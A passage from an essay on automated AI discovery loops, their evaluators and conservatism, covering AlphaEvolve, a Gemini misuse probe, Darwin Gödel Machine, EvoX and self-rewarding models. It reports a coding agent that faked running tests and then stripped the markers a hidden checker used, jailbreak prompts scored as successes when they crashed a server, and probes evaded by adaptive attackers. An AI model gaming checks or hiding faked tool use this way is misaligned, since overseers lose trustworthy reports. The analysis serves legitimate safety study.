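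The studies differ in too many ways for anyone to explain the contrast with confidence. One possible explanation is that vague directions leave an agent room to adapt and a detailed proposal doesn't. During development, Wen and colleagues found that lists of specific ideas prepared in advance worked much worse than vague directions, and that a fixed sequence of research steps worked worse than letting the agents decide how to work.

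In the August study's main runs, agents working on the same fault also tended to use the same type of method. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer over another. Test scores kept rising even though variety stayed flat or fell slightly.

Chen and colleagues repeated the searches for sycophancy and power seeking to see what less familiar ideas would achieve. This time, before any training, an LLM with web access rated how surprising each proposal was given earlier research, and only proposals rated above 60 out of 100 went ahead. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas had averaged 36 and 41.

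On the tests, the novel methods did better than the original ones for sycophancy and about as well for power seeking. In the audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the original, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the original and only slightly better than no training.

These results fit poorly with the selector claim. For power seeking, two methods with similar scores from the same evaluator led to very different behaviour in new situations. The difference was in which proposals had reached the evaluator. There was only one novelty run per fault, so chance may have contributed. But we would expect this outcome when a test doesn't measure something important and the proposals determine how much of it the winner has.

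### Evolving a monitor for Gemini

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on a safety problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Having a second LLM read every request is expensive, so the team used probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activity the main model produces anyway. Existing probes worked poorly on very long prompts, where a harmful request may be a few lines among hundreds of thousands of words of harmless code.

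AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the positions in a prompt, and generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The best design closed about half the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible one. The researchers examined two of the evolved designs. Both relied mainly on the highest-scoring positions, so harmless text around them could not dilute the signal. The researchers had developed the same idea themselves.

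| Probe | Overall weighted error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks disguised in stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| AlphaEvolve, early in the run | 2.87% | 7.8% | 42.3% | 28.1% |
| AlphaEvolve, end of the run | 2.53% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Researchers' chosen design | 2.64% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

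The last two differ in overall error by an amount within the noise, so AlphaEvolve roughly matched the experts. The overall error also reflects a value judgement, because a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

The score that AlphaEvolve optimised did not include jailbreaks or attacks disguised in stories. The early design missed 42.3% of known jailbreaks and the final one missed 11.3%, compared with 2.4% for the attention probe. Both evolved designs did better than the probe on attacks disguised in stories. Optimising one set of errors can therefore increase or reduce others, and the overall figure would not have shown this.

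Kramár and colleagues also describe two problems with evaluators. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, and they think an early jump in the score came from lucky starts. They reduced this effect by training each design several times. In a related search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, AlphaEvolve sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing reply as a success. They then made missing replies count as failures.

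Late in the run, the programs began to include odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers suspect the comments came from one of their own prompts, which had asked the LLM for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. The evaluator did not score comments, so nothing removed them. They were harmless, but they show that a trait of the generator can survive a search of 2,500 designs.

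The paper recommends starting with a short run, comparing the score with measures AlphaEvolve is not optimising, and finding out why they differ before doing a longer run. It warns that building a reliable evaluator takes a lot of work. The wider project informed the monitoring Google now uses on Gemini, but none of the probes stopped attackers who adapted to them.

### Research that people judge by opinion

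All of these experiments had a score to improve. Much of alignment research starts with a choice between proposals that have no such score, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make that choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals for questions such as how to test defences against previously unseen attacks. Ten AI safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings.

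Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear. They estimate that another expert would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

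The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs. The others scored from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI has evidently not brought equal progress on this test, but with only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

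Part of the difficulty is that the models often judged a proposal by how directly it answered the original question, although they and the researchers had both been instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

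A judge that picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time is weak for a loop, because it multiplies the odds of having the better one by only 1.5. A judge that is right 77% of the time multiplies them by about 3.3, and the honesty test in the earlier filtering example multiplied the odds by 18. A loop that relied on a judge this weak would depend heavily on the quality of its generator's proposals.

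Even these figures depend on the experts being right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also pointed out that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web, so neither had much chance to form a considered opinion. The experts' low agreement before discussion suggests that first impressions of a proposal are unreliable, whether they come from people or models.

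### Can such judgements become good enough?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. His 2025 proposal helped inspire the research plan that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* criticises. He thinks research is hard to judge when neither experiments nor formal proofs can test the result, regardless of how much conceptual thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research can be tested too, like ordinary science. People have a fairly good record of evaluating such work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at it.

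Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this kind of research is enough to build an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. That system could then help with the rest, including questions about far more capable AI, which are closer to philosophy. He accepts that people have a worse record of judging answers to these questions.

Critics reply that if an AI reviewer points out a missing assumption in a paper, a researcher can usually confirm it, but cannot easily confirm a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answers that the same is true elsewhere. For example, nobody can prove that an AI looking for faster ways to train models has not overlooked a better one, but people can still measure the ones it finds.

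That is a good answer when the aim is to discover something useful, because missing an idea only means losing its benefit, but it is weaker when the aim is to show that a model is safe, because the reviewer may miss the fault that matters.

More experiments could narrow this disagreement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests giving agents the records of completed research projects whose results are too recent to be in their training data, and asking them to continue the work. Researchers could then compare an agent's judgements with the project's results instead of with people's opinions.

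## Does selection favour familiar ideas?

A discovery loop, like a person judging research, may favour familiar kinds of work. In the honesty loop, an unusual training method could be missing from the results because the judge scored it too low, because the loop kept rewriting one family of methods and stopped producing others, or because the LLM rarely proposed it. These causes need different fixes. Generating more proposals will not help if the judge marks down everything unfamiliar, and a fairer judge will not help if the LLM only suggests common methods.

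A team can find out which cause is responsible by recording all proposals before scoring them, retesting some of the rejected ones, and tracking how the mix of methods changes during a run.

### Why accumulation needs conservatism

Campbell thought some conservatism was unavoidable. In *Evolution and Cognition* he argued that all adaptive processes need "powerful retention mechanisms", because new variants must start from something that already works. His example is flaked spear points, whose makers kept to the same designs for tens of thousands of years. Faithful copying preserves mistakes along with useful features, but a toolmaker who changed everything at once would lose what earlier toolmakers had discovered.

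Retention therefore works against variation. Bickhard and Campbell illustrate this with salt crystals forming in a solution. If the solution is too hot, particles do not stay where they land. At absolute zero they do not move, so they never find a place in the crystal. Crystals can form only at temperatures in between. The size of the edits in a discovery loop has a similar effect. If the LLM rewrites the whole program every time, little of the previous version is kept, and if it changes one number at a time, the search stays close to the first program.

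Selectors also reflect past conditions. In his last paper, Campbell wrote that when natural selection acts on genes, the environment they come to represent is "always a past one". He thought that vicarious selectors such as vision deal better with present surroundings, but rely on assumptions as old as any part of the body. An LLM judge also relies on the past, because it learned what good research looks like from people's earlier ratings. The honesty test is less prone to this problem because it scores the trained model, regardless of how unusual the method was.

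Retention can narrow a search even when no variant scores better than another. Campbell borrowed a model of this from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which learners adopt whatever most of their teachers do. Small, fairly isolated groups then become uniform within a dozen generations, each settling on its own practices. Anthropologists had asked how selection could explain why one people killed twins at birth while a neighbouring people, living in the same conditions, raised them as shamans. The model let Campbell answer without assuming that either custom was useful.

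The same thing could happen in a loop. Suppose 60% of the stored programs use one approach and 40% another, with equal scores. Each prompt shows the LLM three programs drawn at random, and the LLM copies the approach that most of them use. If new programs replace the old ones, the larger group's share grows to 65% after one generation, 97% after five and over 99% after six. Someone looking at the final database might think the evaluator had favoured that approach.

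### How reviewers treat new proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school, described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which gave 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals, and applicants didn't know who reviewed them.

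A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but highly novel proposals scored lower. An earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox and Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Doubts about whether novel projects were feasible could explain only a minority of this drop.

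However, the reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, and differences in closeness accounted for up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts notice more faults in work they understand well, and misread work that is unusual for its field. A conventional proposal from outside the reviewer's field would do best on both counts.

The experiment randomised who read each proposal but could not randomise how novel the proposals were. Boudreau and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations but acknowledge that highly novel projects may have had worse prospects on average, in which case the lower scores would be accurate.

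In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of less closely related journals. The most novel articles were more likely than others to become very highly cited in the long run, but novel articles were less likely to be among the most cited in the short run. Novel articles also typically appeared in journals with a lower impact factor (a measure of a journal's recent citations) than expected.

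A funder who looked only at the first few years of citations would reject some of the most influential work. Many automated loops evaluate results even sooner. Karpathy's autoresearch trains each model for five minutes, so it discards a change that slows learning at first but would produce a better model after a day.

### When risky science leaves no successors

Reviewers need not dislike novelty for science to become more conservative. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, adapts Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories, whose most successful members found new ones. Each of the 100 laboratories does either conservative or risky science. A conservative project succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit. A risky project succeeds less often but earns more, and some risky laboratories are much better at it than others. O'Connor draws a random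 number *x* between 0 and 1 for each and sets its success rate to

*p* = max(0, *cx*² − *f*).

With *c* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.02, about a third of risky laboratories never succeed, and the best succeed 18% of the time. In each round, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. Another ten are chosen at random, and the laboratory with the most credit among them founds a new one of the same type.

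Selection in this model favours the highest-earning laboratories, whether cautious or risky. If a risky success earns 10 units, the average risky laboratory earns about 0.5 per round and the average conservative one 0.8. The two types still took over equally often, because the best risky laboratories earn up to 1.8 per round and successors come from the top of the ranking. When O'Connor raised the reward to nearly 16 units, which makes the averages equal, risky science took over in every simulation.

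In O'Connor's model, choosing from larger samples, which makes competition fiercer, helped risky science further. *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), by the philosopher Kyle Stanford, gives competition for jobs as one explanation for growing conservatism in science, and this result counts against that explanation. Competition could still make individual scientists choose safer projects, an effect the model leaves out.

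Risky science does badly when students cannot inherit their adviser's success. The student of an economist who models how couples bargain can build another such model, but a student of Einstein cannot count on making a comparable discovery. If a risky success earns 7 units, about 18% of risky laboratories earn more than a conservative one. When students inherit their adviser's success rate, those laboratories' descendants can spread. When each student draws a new rate, only about 18% of students will earn more than a conservative laboratory, however successful their adviser was. Conservative science usually won in the simulations where students rarely inherited the rate.

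O'Connor presents this as a way selection could make science conservative, without claiming that it has. Students in the model never switch between risky and conservative work, though real students can.

A discovery loop also tends to reward extremes. Suppose familiar training methods average 70 points with a standard deviation of 3, unusual ones average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and both sets of scores are normally distributed. The best of five familiar methods will score about 73.5 on average, and the best of five unusual ones about 71.6. With 100 of each, the averages rise to 77.5 for the familiar methods and 85.1 for the unusual ones. The same evaluator therefore favours familiar methods when few are tested and unusual methods when many are.

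Even if the loop stores the winning program, the LLM can remove what made it unusual when rewriting it. The program's descendants can then lose its advantage, much like the students who draw a new success rate.

### What language models tend to propose

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had an LLM write 4,000 research ideas on a topic. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 were left. Yet expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from the LLM, rated its ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Reviewers can find an idea novel even when the LLM suggests it over and over.

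In their follow-up study a year later, 43 researchers carried out ideas from both sources. Once reviewers could see the results, scores fell more for the LLM's ideas than for the human ones. Part of the early enthusiasm for the LLM's ideas was mistaken, so judges can overrate unfamiliar ideas as well as underrate them.

Switching to a different LLM may bring less variety than expected. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, compared many models' answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers were versions of two metaphors, time as a river and time as a weaver. Research ideas may vary more than metaphors, but a team that combines several models to broaden its search should measure how much the models' proposals differ.

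Some evidence also suggests that AI narrows what scientists study, though this evidence covers AI tools in general rather than LLMs' ideas. For *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 4.6% smaller. AI tools work best where data are plentiful, which may draw scientists towards the same areas. The study was observational, so it cannot establish how much of the difference AI caused.

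Whether an idea is familiar also depends on who is judging it. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes a loop in which LLM agents redesigned the model that ranks hotels for a large travel website. The agents' most useful ideas were standard in language and image processing, but nobody had used them in the site's ranking system. An LLM's preference for common ideas can therefore help a team that usually draws on a narrower range of ideas than the LLM does.

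### Short-sighted loops and a researcher's taste

Wu and Hsieh's loop also shows how easily a good idea can be discarded. The engineers' new design had improved ranking accuracy over the old system by 0.118 points on a 100-point scale. When the agents joined five separate records of each user's behaviour into one long sequence, the gain shrank to 0.068. Under autoresearch's rule, the loop would have dropped the single-sequence design at this point. Instead, the agents identified the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, as a possible cause. Lowering it raised the same design's gain to 0.159, and further changes raised it to 0.201.

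The loop had a setting for how long to persist with a version that scored worse. Three LLMs voted on whether to keep or undo each change, and a person decided when they disagreed. Wu and Hsieh nevertheless warn of a "myopic feedback loop", in which agents favour ideas that raise the score immediately over ideas that would help later. They think preventing this requires a person's research taste, at least for now. Their warning is based on experience with one system rather than a comparison, and each score comes from a single run.

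The robot-navigation study compared runs with and without the stored profile of a researcher's taste. Zhang and colleagues built their loop because an earlier one had kept refining its best design. In the new loop, the agents had to write down before each experiment what they expected and what result would prove them wrong, and they could not change this afterwards. In one line of research, they recorded a gain of 2.6 points as a failure because they had predicted at least 3. With or without the profile, the loop refuted about three quarters of its hypotheses and did not go back to refining its best design. The written predictions are a plausible reason, but the study had no run without them.

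The profile mainly affected where the loop searched. Without it, the loop found separately in about seven of its eleven lines of research that the program demonstrating navigation never stepped sideways, before acting on this in one of them. With the profile, lessons from one line reached the others sooner. Five experiments in the run with the profile tried to adapt a finished controller, compared with none of the 34 in the other run. One of these experiments added a filter to prevent collisions and raised a controller's score from 87.5 to 92.4, although the researchers had picked the best of five settings using the same tests.

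However, adapting a finished controller was one of four directions the profile listed as worth searching. The wider search therefore followed one researcher's idea of what a wide search should include, and another researcher's profile would have led it elsewhere. Each run also had a different operator, so the profile may not explain every difference between the runs.

### Rewarding difference

A loop can also reward variety directly. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal altogether, and tested it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). In one task, a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze. Novelty search works as follows:

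1. Run each variant and record a description of what it did, in this case where the robot ended up.
2. Calculate the average distance from that point to the nearest end points of other variants, both current and stored.
3. Use the variants with the largest averages as parents.
4. Store the end points that are new enough, so that going back to them earns little.

If earlier robots stopped at 2, 3 and 4 metres along a corridor, a robot that stops at 9 metres gets a novelty score of 5.5, the average distance to its two nearest neighbours. One that stops at 3.5 metres gets 0.5.

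On a hard maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs. A search that rewarded robots for ending close to the exit succeeded in only 3, because dead ends near the exit scored well and the right route first led away from it.

Novelty search still depends on a judgement about which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they ended up, so two robots that reached the same place by different routes counted as the same. This suited an enclosed maze, but when they opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places to stop outside, and novelty search rarely found the goal.

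Quality-diversity methods reward both difference and performance. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts variants into cells like those in RankEvolve's database and keeps the best variant in each. A person chooses the features that define the cells. AlphaEvolve's database is partly based on MAP-Elites.

An archive for the honesty loop could have four cells, defined by whether the training examples come from the small model itself or another model, and whether the method trains by imitation or reward. The scores below are invented.

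| Proposal | Source of examples | Type of training | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same model | Imitation | 62 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Same model | Imitation | 70 | Replaces proposal 1 |
| 3 | Other model | Reward | 41 | Fills an empty cell |
| 4 | Same model | Imitation | 68 | Discarded, because proposal 2 is better |
| 5 | Other model | Reward | 55 | Replaces proposal 3 |
| 6 | Same model | Reward | 49 | Fills an empty cell |
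| 7 (an edit of 5) | Same model | Reward | 74 | Replaces proposal 6 |

After six proposals, the archive holds methods scoring 70, 55 and 49, and the fourth cell is empty. A loop that kept the three highest scorers would hold methods scoring 70, 68 and 62, all from the same cell. It would have rejected proposal 5, so it could not have edited that method into proposal 7, which scored highest.

The benefit depends on the choice of features. Suppose the archive had just two cells, one for short programs and one for long, and proposal 2 was short and proposal 4 long. The archive would have kept those two very similar methods and rejected proposal 5, whatever its length. Program length is easy to measure, but it may have little to do with how a method affects honesty.

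Someone also has to choose the number of cells. With 480 tests, four cells could receive 120 each, but 100 cells would receive fewer than five each, too few to improve much on the first method in each cell. An LLM can judge novelty instead, as in the novelty-only runs of Anthropic's August study, but then which differences count depends on what the LLM rates as surprising.

### Caution and lock-in

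Conservatism can protect a loop from harmful new ideas. People usually learn how reliable a test is by trying it on methods they know, and an unfamiliar method may fail in a way that nobody thought to test for. In the earlier filtering example, the honesty test passed 5% of the bad methods, and 15% of the methods the loop kept were good. If the test passes 30% of the bad methods when they are unfamiliar, and everything else stays the same, only 3% of the unfamiliar methods it keeps will be good. It is then reasonable to demand more evidence for an unfamiliar method. Caution is also reasonable because large searches favour extreme scores, and a method that exploits a fault in the test also gets an extreme score.

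A mistaken standard may reject the variants that would reveal the mistake. If the honesty test never penalises dodging a question, the loop may come to store mostly methods that teach evasion. A judge trained on those results would learn to associate honesty with evasive answers. A method that produced a model that answers plainly but occasionally lies would score lower and disappear. An archive with separate cells for models that answer and models that dodge would keep both for people to compare, but somebody would first have to think that the difference mattered.

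Requiring more evidence where a mistake would do more harm also helps here. A team can keep unusual methods in the search but demand much stronger evidence before using one to train a released model. This works if variants are harmless during storage and testing, which is a safer assumption for a method that trains a small, isolated model than for an agent with internet access.

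## Can retained results change the standards that selected them?

The models a loop keeps can lead to changes in its honesty test, for better or worse. People may notice that the most "honest" models hardly answer anything and fix the test, but a judge trained on those models may also start scoring evasive answers higher. Both kinds of change can happen in science too, because scientists' ideas of good work have changed along with their theories.

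### Doubting a little at a time

In *Evolution and Cognition*, Campbell argued that scientific reasoning rests on thousands of unproved assumptions, any of which may turn out to be false, rather than on a few certain axioms, as people picture it from Euclid's geometry. Nobody can question all these assumptions at once, because each test relies on some of the others. A chemist who suspects a thermometer can check it in boiling water, but then has to trust the published boiling point. Campbell considered it central to science to trust most beliefs while challenging a few, in a ratio of about 99 to 1.

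His example is British astronomers and physicists, who went from overwhelming faith in Newton's theory of gravity to complete acceptance of Einstein's between 1915 and 1925. They could change their minds about gravity because they still trusted their telescopes, their arithmetic and most of each other's reports.

Campbell thought that methods develop in a similar way, since the rules of method largely summarise what has worked. Researchers who carried out experimental lobotomies at first also performed sham operations, in case the shock of surgery explained the changes in behaviour, but later stopped. Drug trials still hide from patients and doctors who is getting the drug. A control is worth using only while the explanation it rules out is plausible, and earlier results help researchers judge whether it is.

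Campbell acknowledged a weakness in this strategy. Scientists test only the rival explanations that their community finds plausible, so a mistake everyone shares can survive for a long time among the trusted 99%.

### Standards that evolve with ideas

Stephen Toulmin went further in *Human Understanding* (1972). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that ideas of rationality are purely local and that they evolve too. In his view, what counts as a good reason in one field and century may not count in another, and no permanent standard applies to all of them.

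Toulmin had earlier discussed the case of motion. Aristotle's followers thought that a moving cart needed something to keep it moving. After Newton, only a change of speed or direction needed explaining. The new physics changed which questions deserved an answer, as well as the answers to old questions.

According to the encyclopedia, this view also seems to rule out any overall goal for science, a consequence few philosophers have accepted. If scientists in each period judge theories by their own standards, later theories will fit later standards, but this doesn't make them better. In the same way, a database full of evasive models would fully meet the standards of a judge that rates evasion highly.

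### Laudan's mutual correction

In *Science and Values* (1984), the American philosopher Larry Laudan tried to let standards change without giving up on progress. He argued that theories, methods and aims can each give grounds for revising the others. For example, researchers changed how they test drugs because they discovered that many patients improve after taking a dummy pill. Laudan was rejecting the view that scientists settle disputes about theories by appealing to methods and disputes about methods by appealing to aims, while nothing can settle a dispute about aims.

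In one of his longer examples, most natural philosophers in the early eighteenth century took from Newton the aim of deriving laws from observation and avoiding speculation about things that nobody could observe. By the middle of the century, several of them had theories that conflicted with this aim. Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by tiny particles that strike every object from all directions. Le Sage proposed that two nearby objects shield each other from some of the particles, so the rest push them together. David Hartley explained sensation by vibrations in an invisible ether that filled the nerves.

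Critics could dismiss such theories without examining them, because the method behind them was forbidden. Le Sage and Hartley responded by defending a method in which a scientist guesses at a hidden cause, works out what would follow from it, and accepts the guess if enough of its consequences prove correct. By the 1840s, leading writers on scientific method such as John Herschel and William Whewell had endorsed versions of this approach. In Laudan's account, the official aim conflicted with theories that scientists valued, and they eventually revised the aim.

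The obvious objection is that people who liked certain theories changed the rules to allow them. If theories, methods and aims can all change, a series of small, reasonable changes could lead to a science its founders would have hated but that counts as a success by its new aims. The philosopher John Worrall argued in *The Value of a Fixed Methodology* (1988) that some principles of evaluation must stay fixed, or nobody would have a basis for calling the changes progress.

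Laudan replies that people can criticise an aim without appealing to a higher one. They can show that nobody could achieve it, or that nobody could tell whether they had. Certainty about universal laws is unachievable, for example, because no finite number of observations can provide it. They can also show that an aim conflicts with what its supporters do, as when scientists who condemn speculation praise a speculative theory. Laudan says progress is always relative to some aim. People today can ask whether past changes served today's aims, even if the scientists who made those changes had different aims.

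These criticisms rule out some aims, but they leave many bad ones. A loop whose aim is a high honesty score, and which produces evasive models, has an achievable aim that fits its practice exactly. A loop that can edit its aim can also easily remove any conflict between that aim and its practice. Laudan's network explains how individual revisions can be reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that a long series of them is.

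### Systems that may change only the variants

The designers of a discovery system decide which parts a run may alter. An AlphaEvolve run can change only programs, while the evaluator, the rule for choosing parents and the LLM's weights stay fixed. According to *AgentDiscover*, changing only programs was enough to set new records on about one in five of the 50 or more unsolved mathematics problems that AlphaEvolve's developers tried. Retained programs can affect the evaluator only through users, who often rewrite it between runs.

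### An agent that edits its own code

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of an LLM and the code that gives it instructions and tools. It then repeats this cycle:

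1. The system draws a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The archive keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

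The first agent solved 20.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. For example, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, so part of the gain came from agents becoming better at improving agents.

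The LLM, the benchmark and the rules of the archive stayed fixed, so the benchmark served as Campbell's trusted background. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested each winner on the benchmark not used to select it. The SWE-bench winner solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the Polyglot winner did. The Polyglot winner brought only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

A side experiment shows how a fixed standard can fail. The LLM sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that all had passed, when it had not run any. The researchers wanted agents that no longer did this. The system's code put markers in its records whenever the model actually used a tool, and a hidden checker looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate faked tool use. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its ancestry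 by removing the markers from the code, so the model could still invent tool use without the checker detecting it.

The agents had instructions to leave the markers alone and could not see or edit the checker, but the checker depended on records that the agents' own code produced. A standard is fixed only if the loop also cannot change the evidence the standard uses.

### Changing how the search works

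In other systems, the loop may change its own search procedure. In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let an LLM rewrite the search strategy during a run. This strategy determines which earlier programs the LLM sees and whether it is asked for a small refinement, a redesign or an edit of any kind. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, still relies on people to change its search procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how its designers changed the rule for choosing parents so that it depends on how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs.

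Each strategy gets a trial period of *W* attempts. If *s* is the best program's score at the start of the period and Δ is the improvement by the end, the strategy scores

Δ × log(1 + *s*)/√*W*.

The logarithm weights gains more heavily for programs that are already good, so the same gain counts twice as much from a starting score of 3 as from 1. If Δ is too small, an LLM writes a new strategy based on how earlier strategies performed and what the current programs are like. EvoX switches to the new strategy if it passes a validity check, and keeps all the programs found so far.

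On a set of 172 programming problems, EvoX had a median score of 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best other open system given the same number of attempts. On circle packing, where earlier systems were already close to the best known result, EvoX reached 2.636 and AlphaEvolve 2.635.

In EvoX, the evaluator, the formula for scoring strategies and the threshold for replacing them stayed fixed. EvoX can therefore correct a poor way of searching, but only toward a higher score. If the evaluator has a loophole, a strategy that finds it will show a large Δ and look excellent. *AgentDiscover*'s agent has more freedom because it can change its search strategy at any time, but a separate server does the scoring.

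In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed another fixed part, the human-written routine that the Darwin Gödel Machine used to turn test results into instructions for the next change. A "hyperagent" is a single program containing an agent that does the task and a second agent that edits programs, including its own code.

One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The first agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format, so part of the later gain came from learning the format. After 100 rounds, the best hyperagents were right about 71% of the time on new papers, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. When the original editing agent had to make every change, the median score stayed at zero.

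The researchers then tested whether the improved editing agents were better at improving things in general. They moved these agents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and froze them so that they could edit only the grading agent. Within 50 attempts, they produced graders with a median accuracy of 62%, compared with zero for the original editing agent's graders. The hyperagents had developed records of past scores and notes on what had gone wrong, which are useful for almost any task. This advantage shrank in longer runs where the editing agent could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that chance could explain.

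The tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that this makes experiments safer and more stable but limits how far a system can modify itself, and they see letting agents alter these parts as a promising next step. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) also treats fixed, human-designed loops as a limitation and calls for agents that can evaluate and adapt their own learning. However, any part that an agent can edit is harder to use as a check on that agent.

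### When the model is also the judge

Self-rewarding systems let the judge change. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model, on 3,200 questions and answers written by people. They added 1,630 examples of scoring an answer, chosen to agree with human rankings. Each later round worked as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new questions.
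2. The model being trained wrote four answers to each question.
3. The same model scored every answer out of five, three times, and took the average.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, and training made the model more likely to give the first kind of answer than the second.

The trained model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round. GPT-4, as an outside judge, compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of these comparisons before the first such round, 15.4% after one and 20.4% after two. The scores it gave also agreed more closely with human rankings. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped it use what it already knew.

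The human examples and the scoring instructions stayed fixed. The instructions offered one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and none specifically for truth. Two more rounds of training could change how the judge applied these five criteria, but the process had no way to add another.

Later work has tried to improve the judging. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgements and trains on the results, because a judge that stops improving makes reward hacking more likely. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of its reasoning, since earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. But *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most self-rewarding methods focus on improving the answers rather than the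 judge, and warns that LLM judges can favour models similar to themselves. That concern extends to self-rewarding models, where the judge and the model being judged are the same.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. Training then makes likely answers more likely. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each round squares the odds between them. Over three rounds, the first answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. This is useful if the model's first choice is usually right. When that choice is wrong, the model becomes more confident in it, and the rewards it gives itself still rise.

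### An illustration of drift

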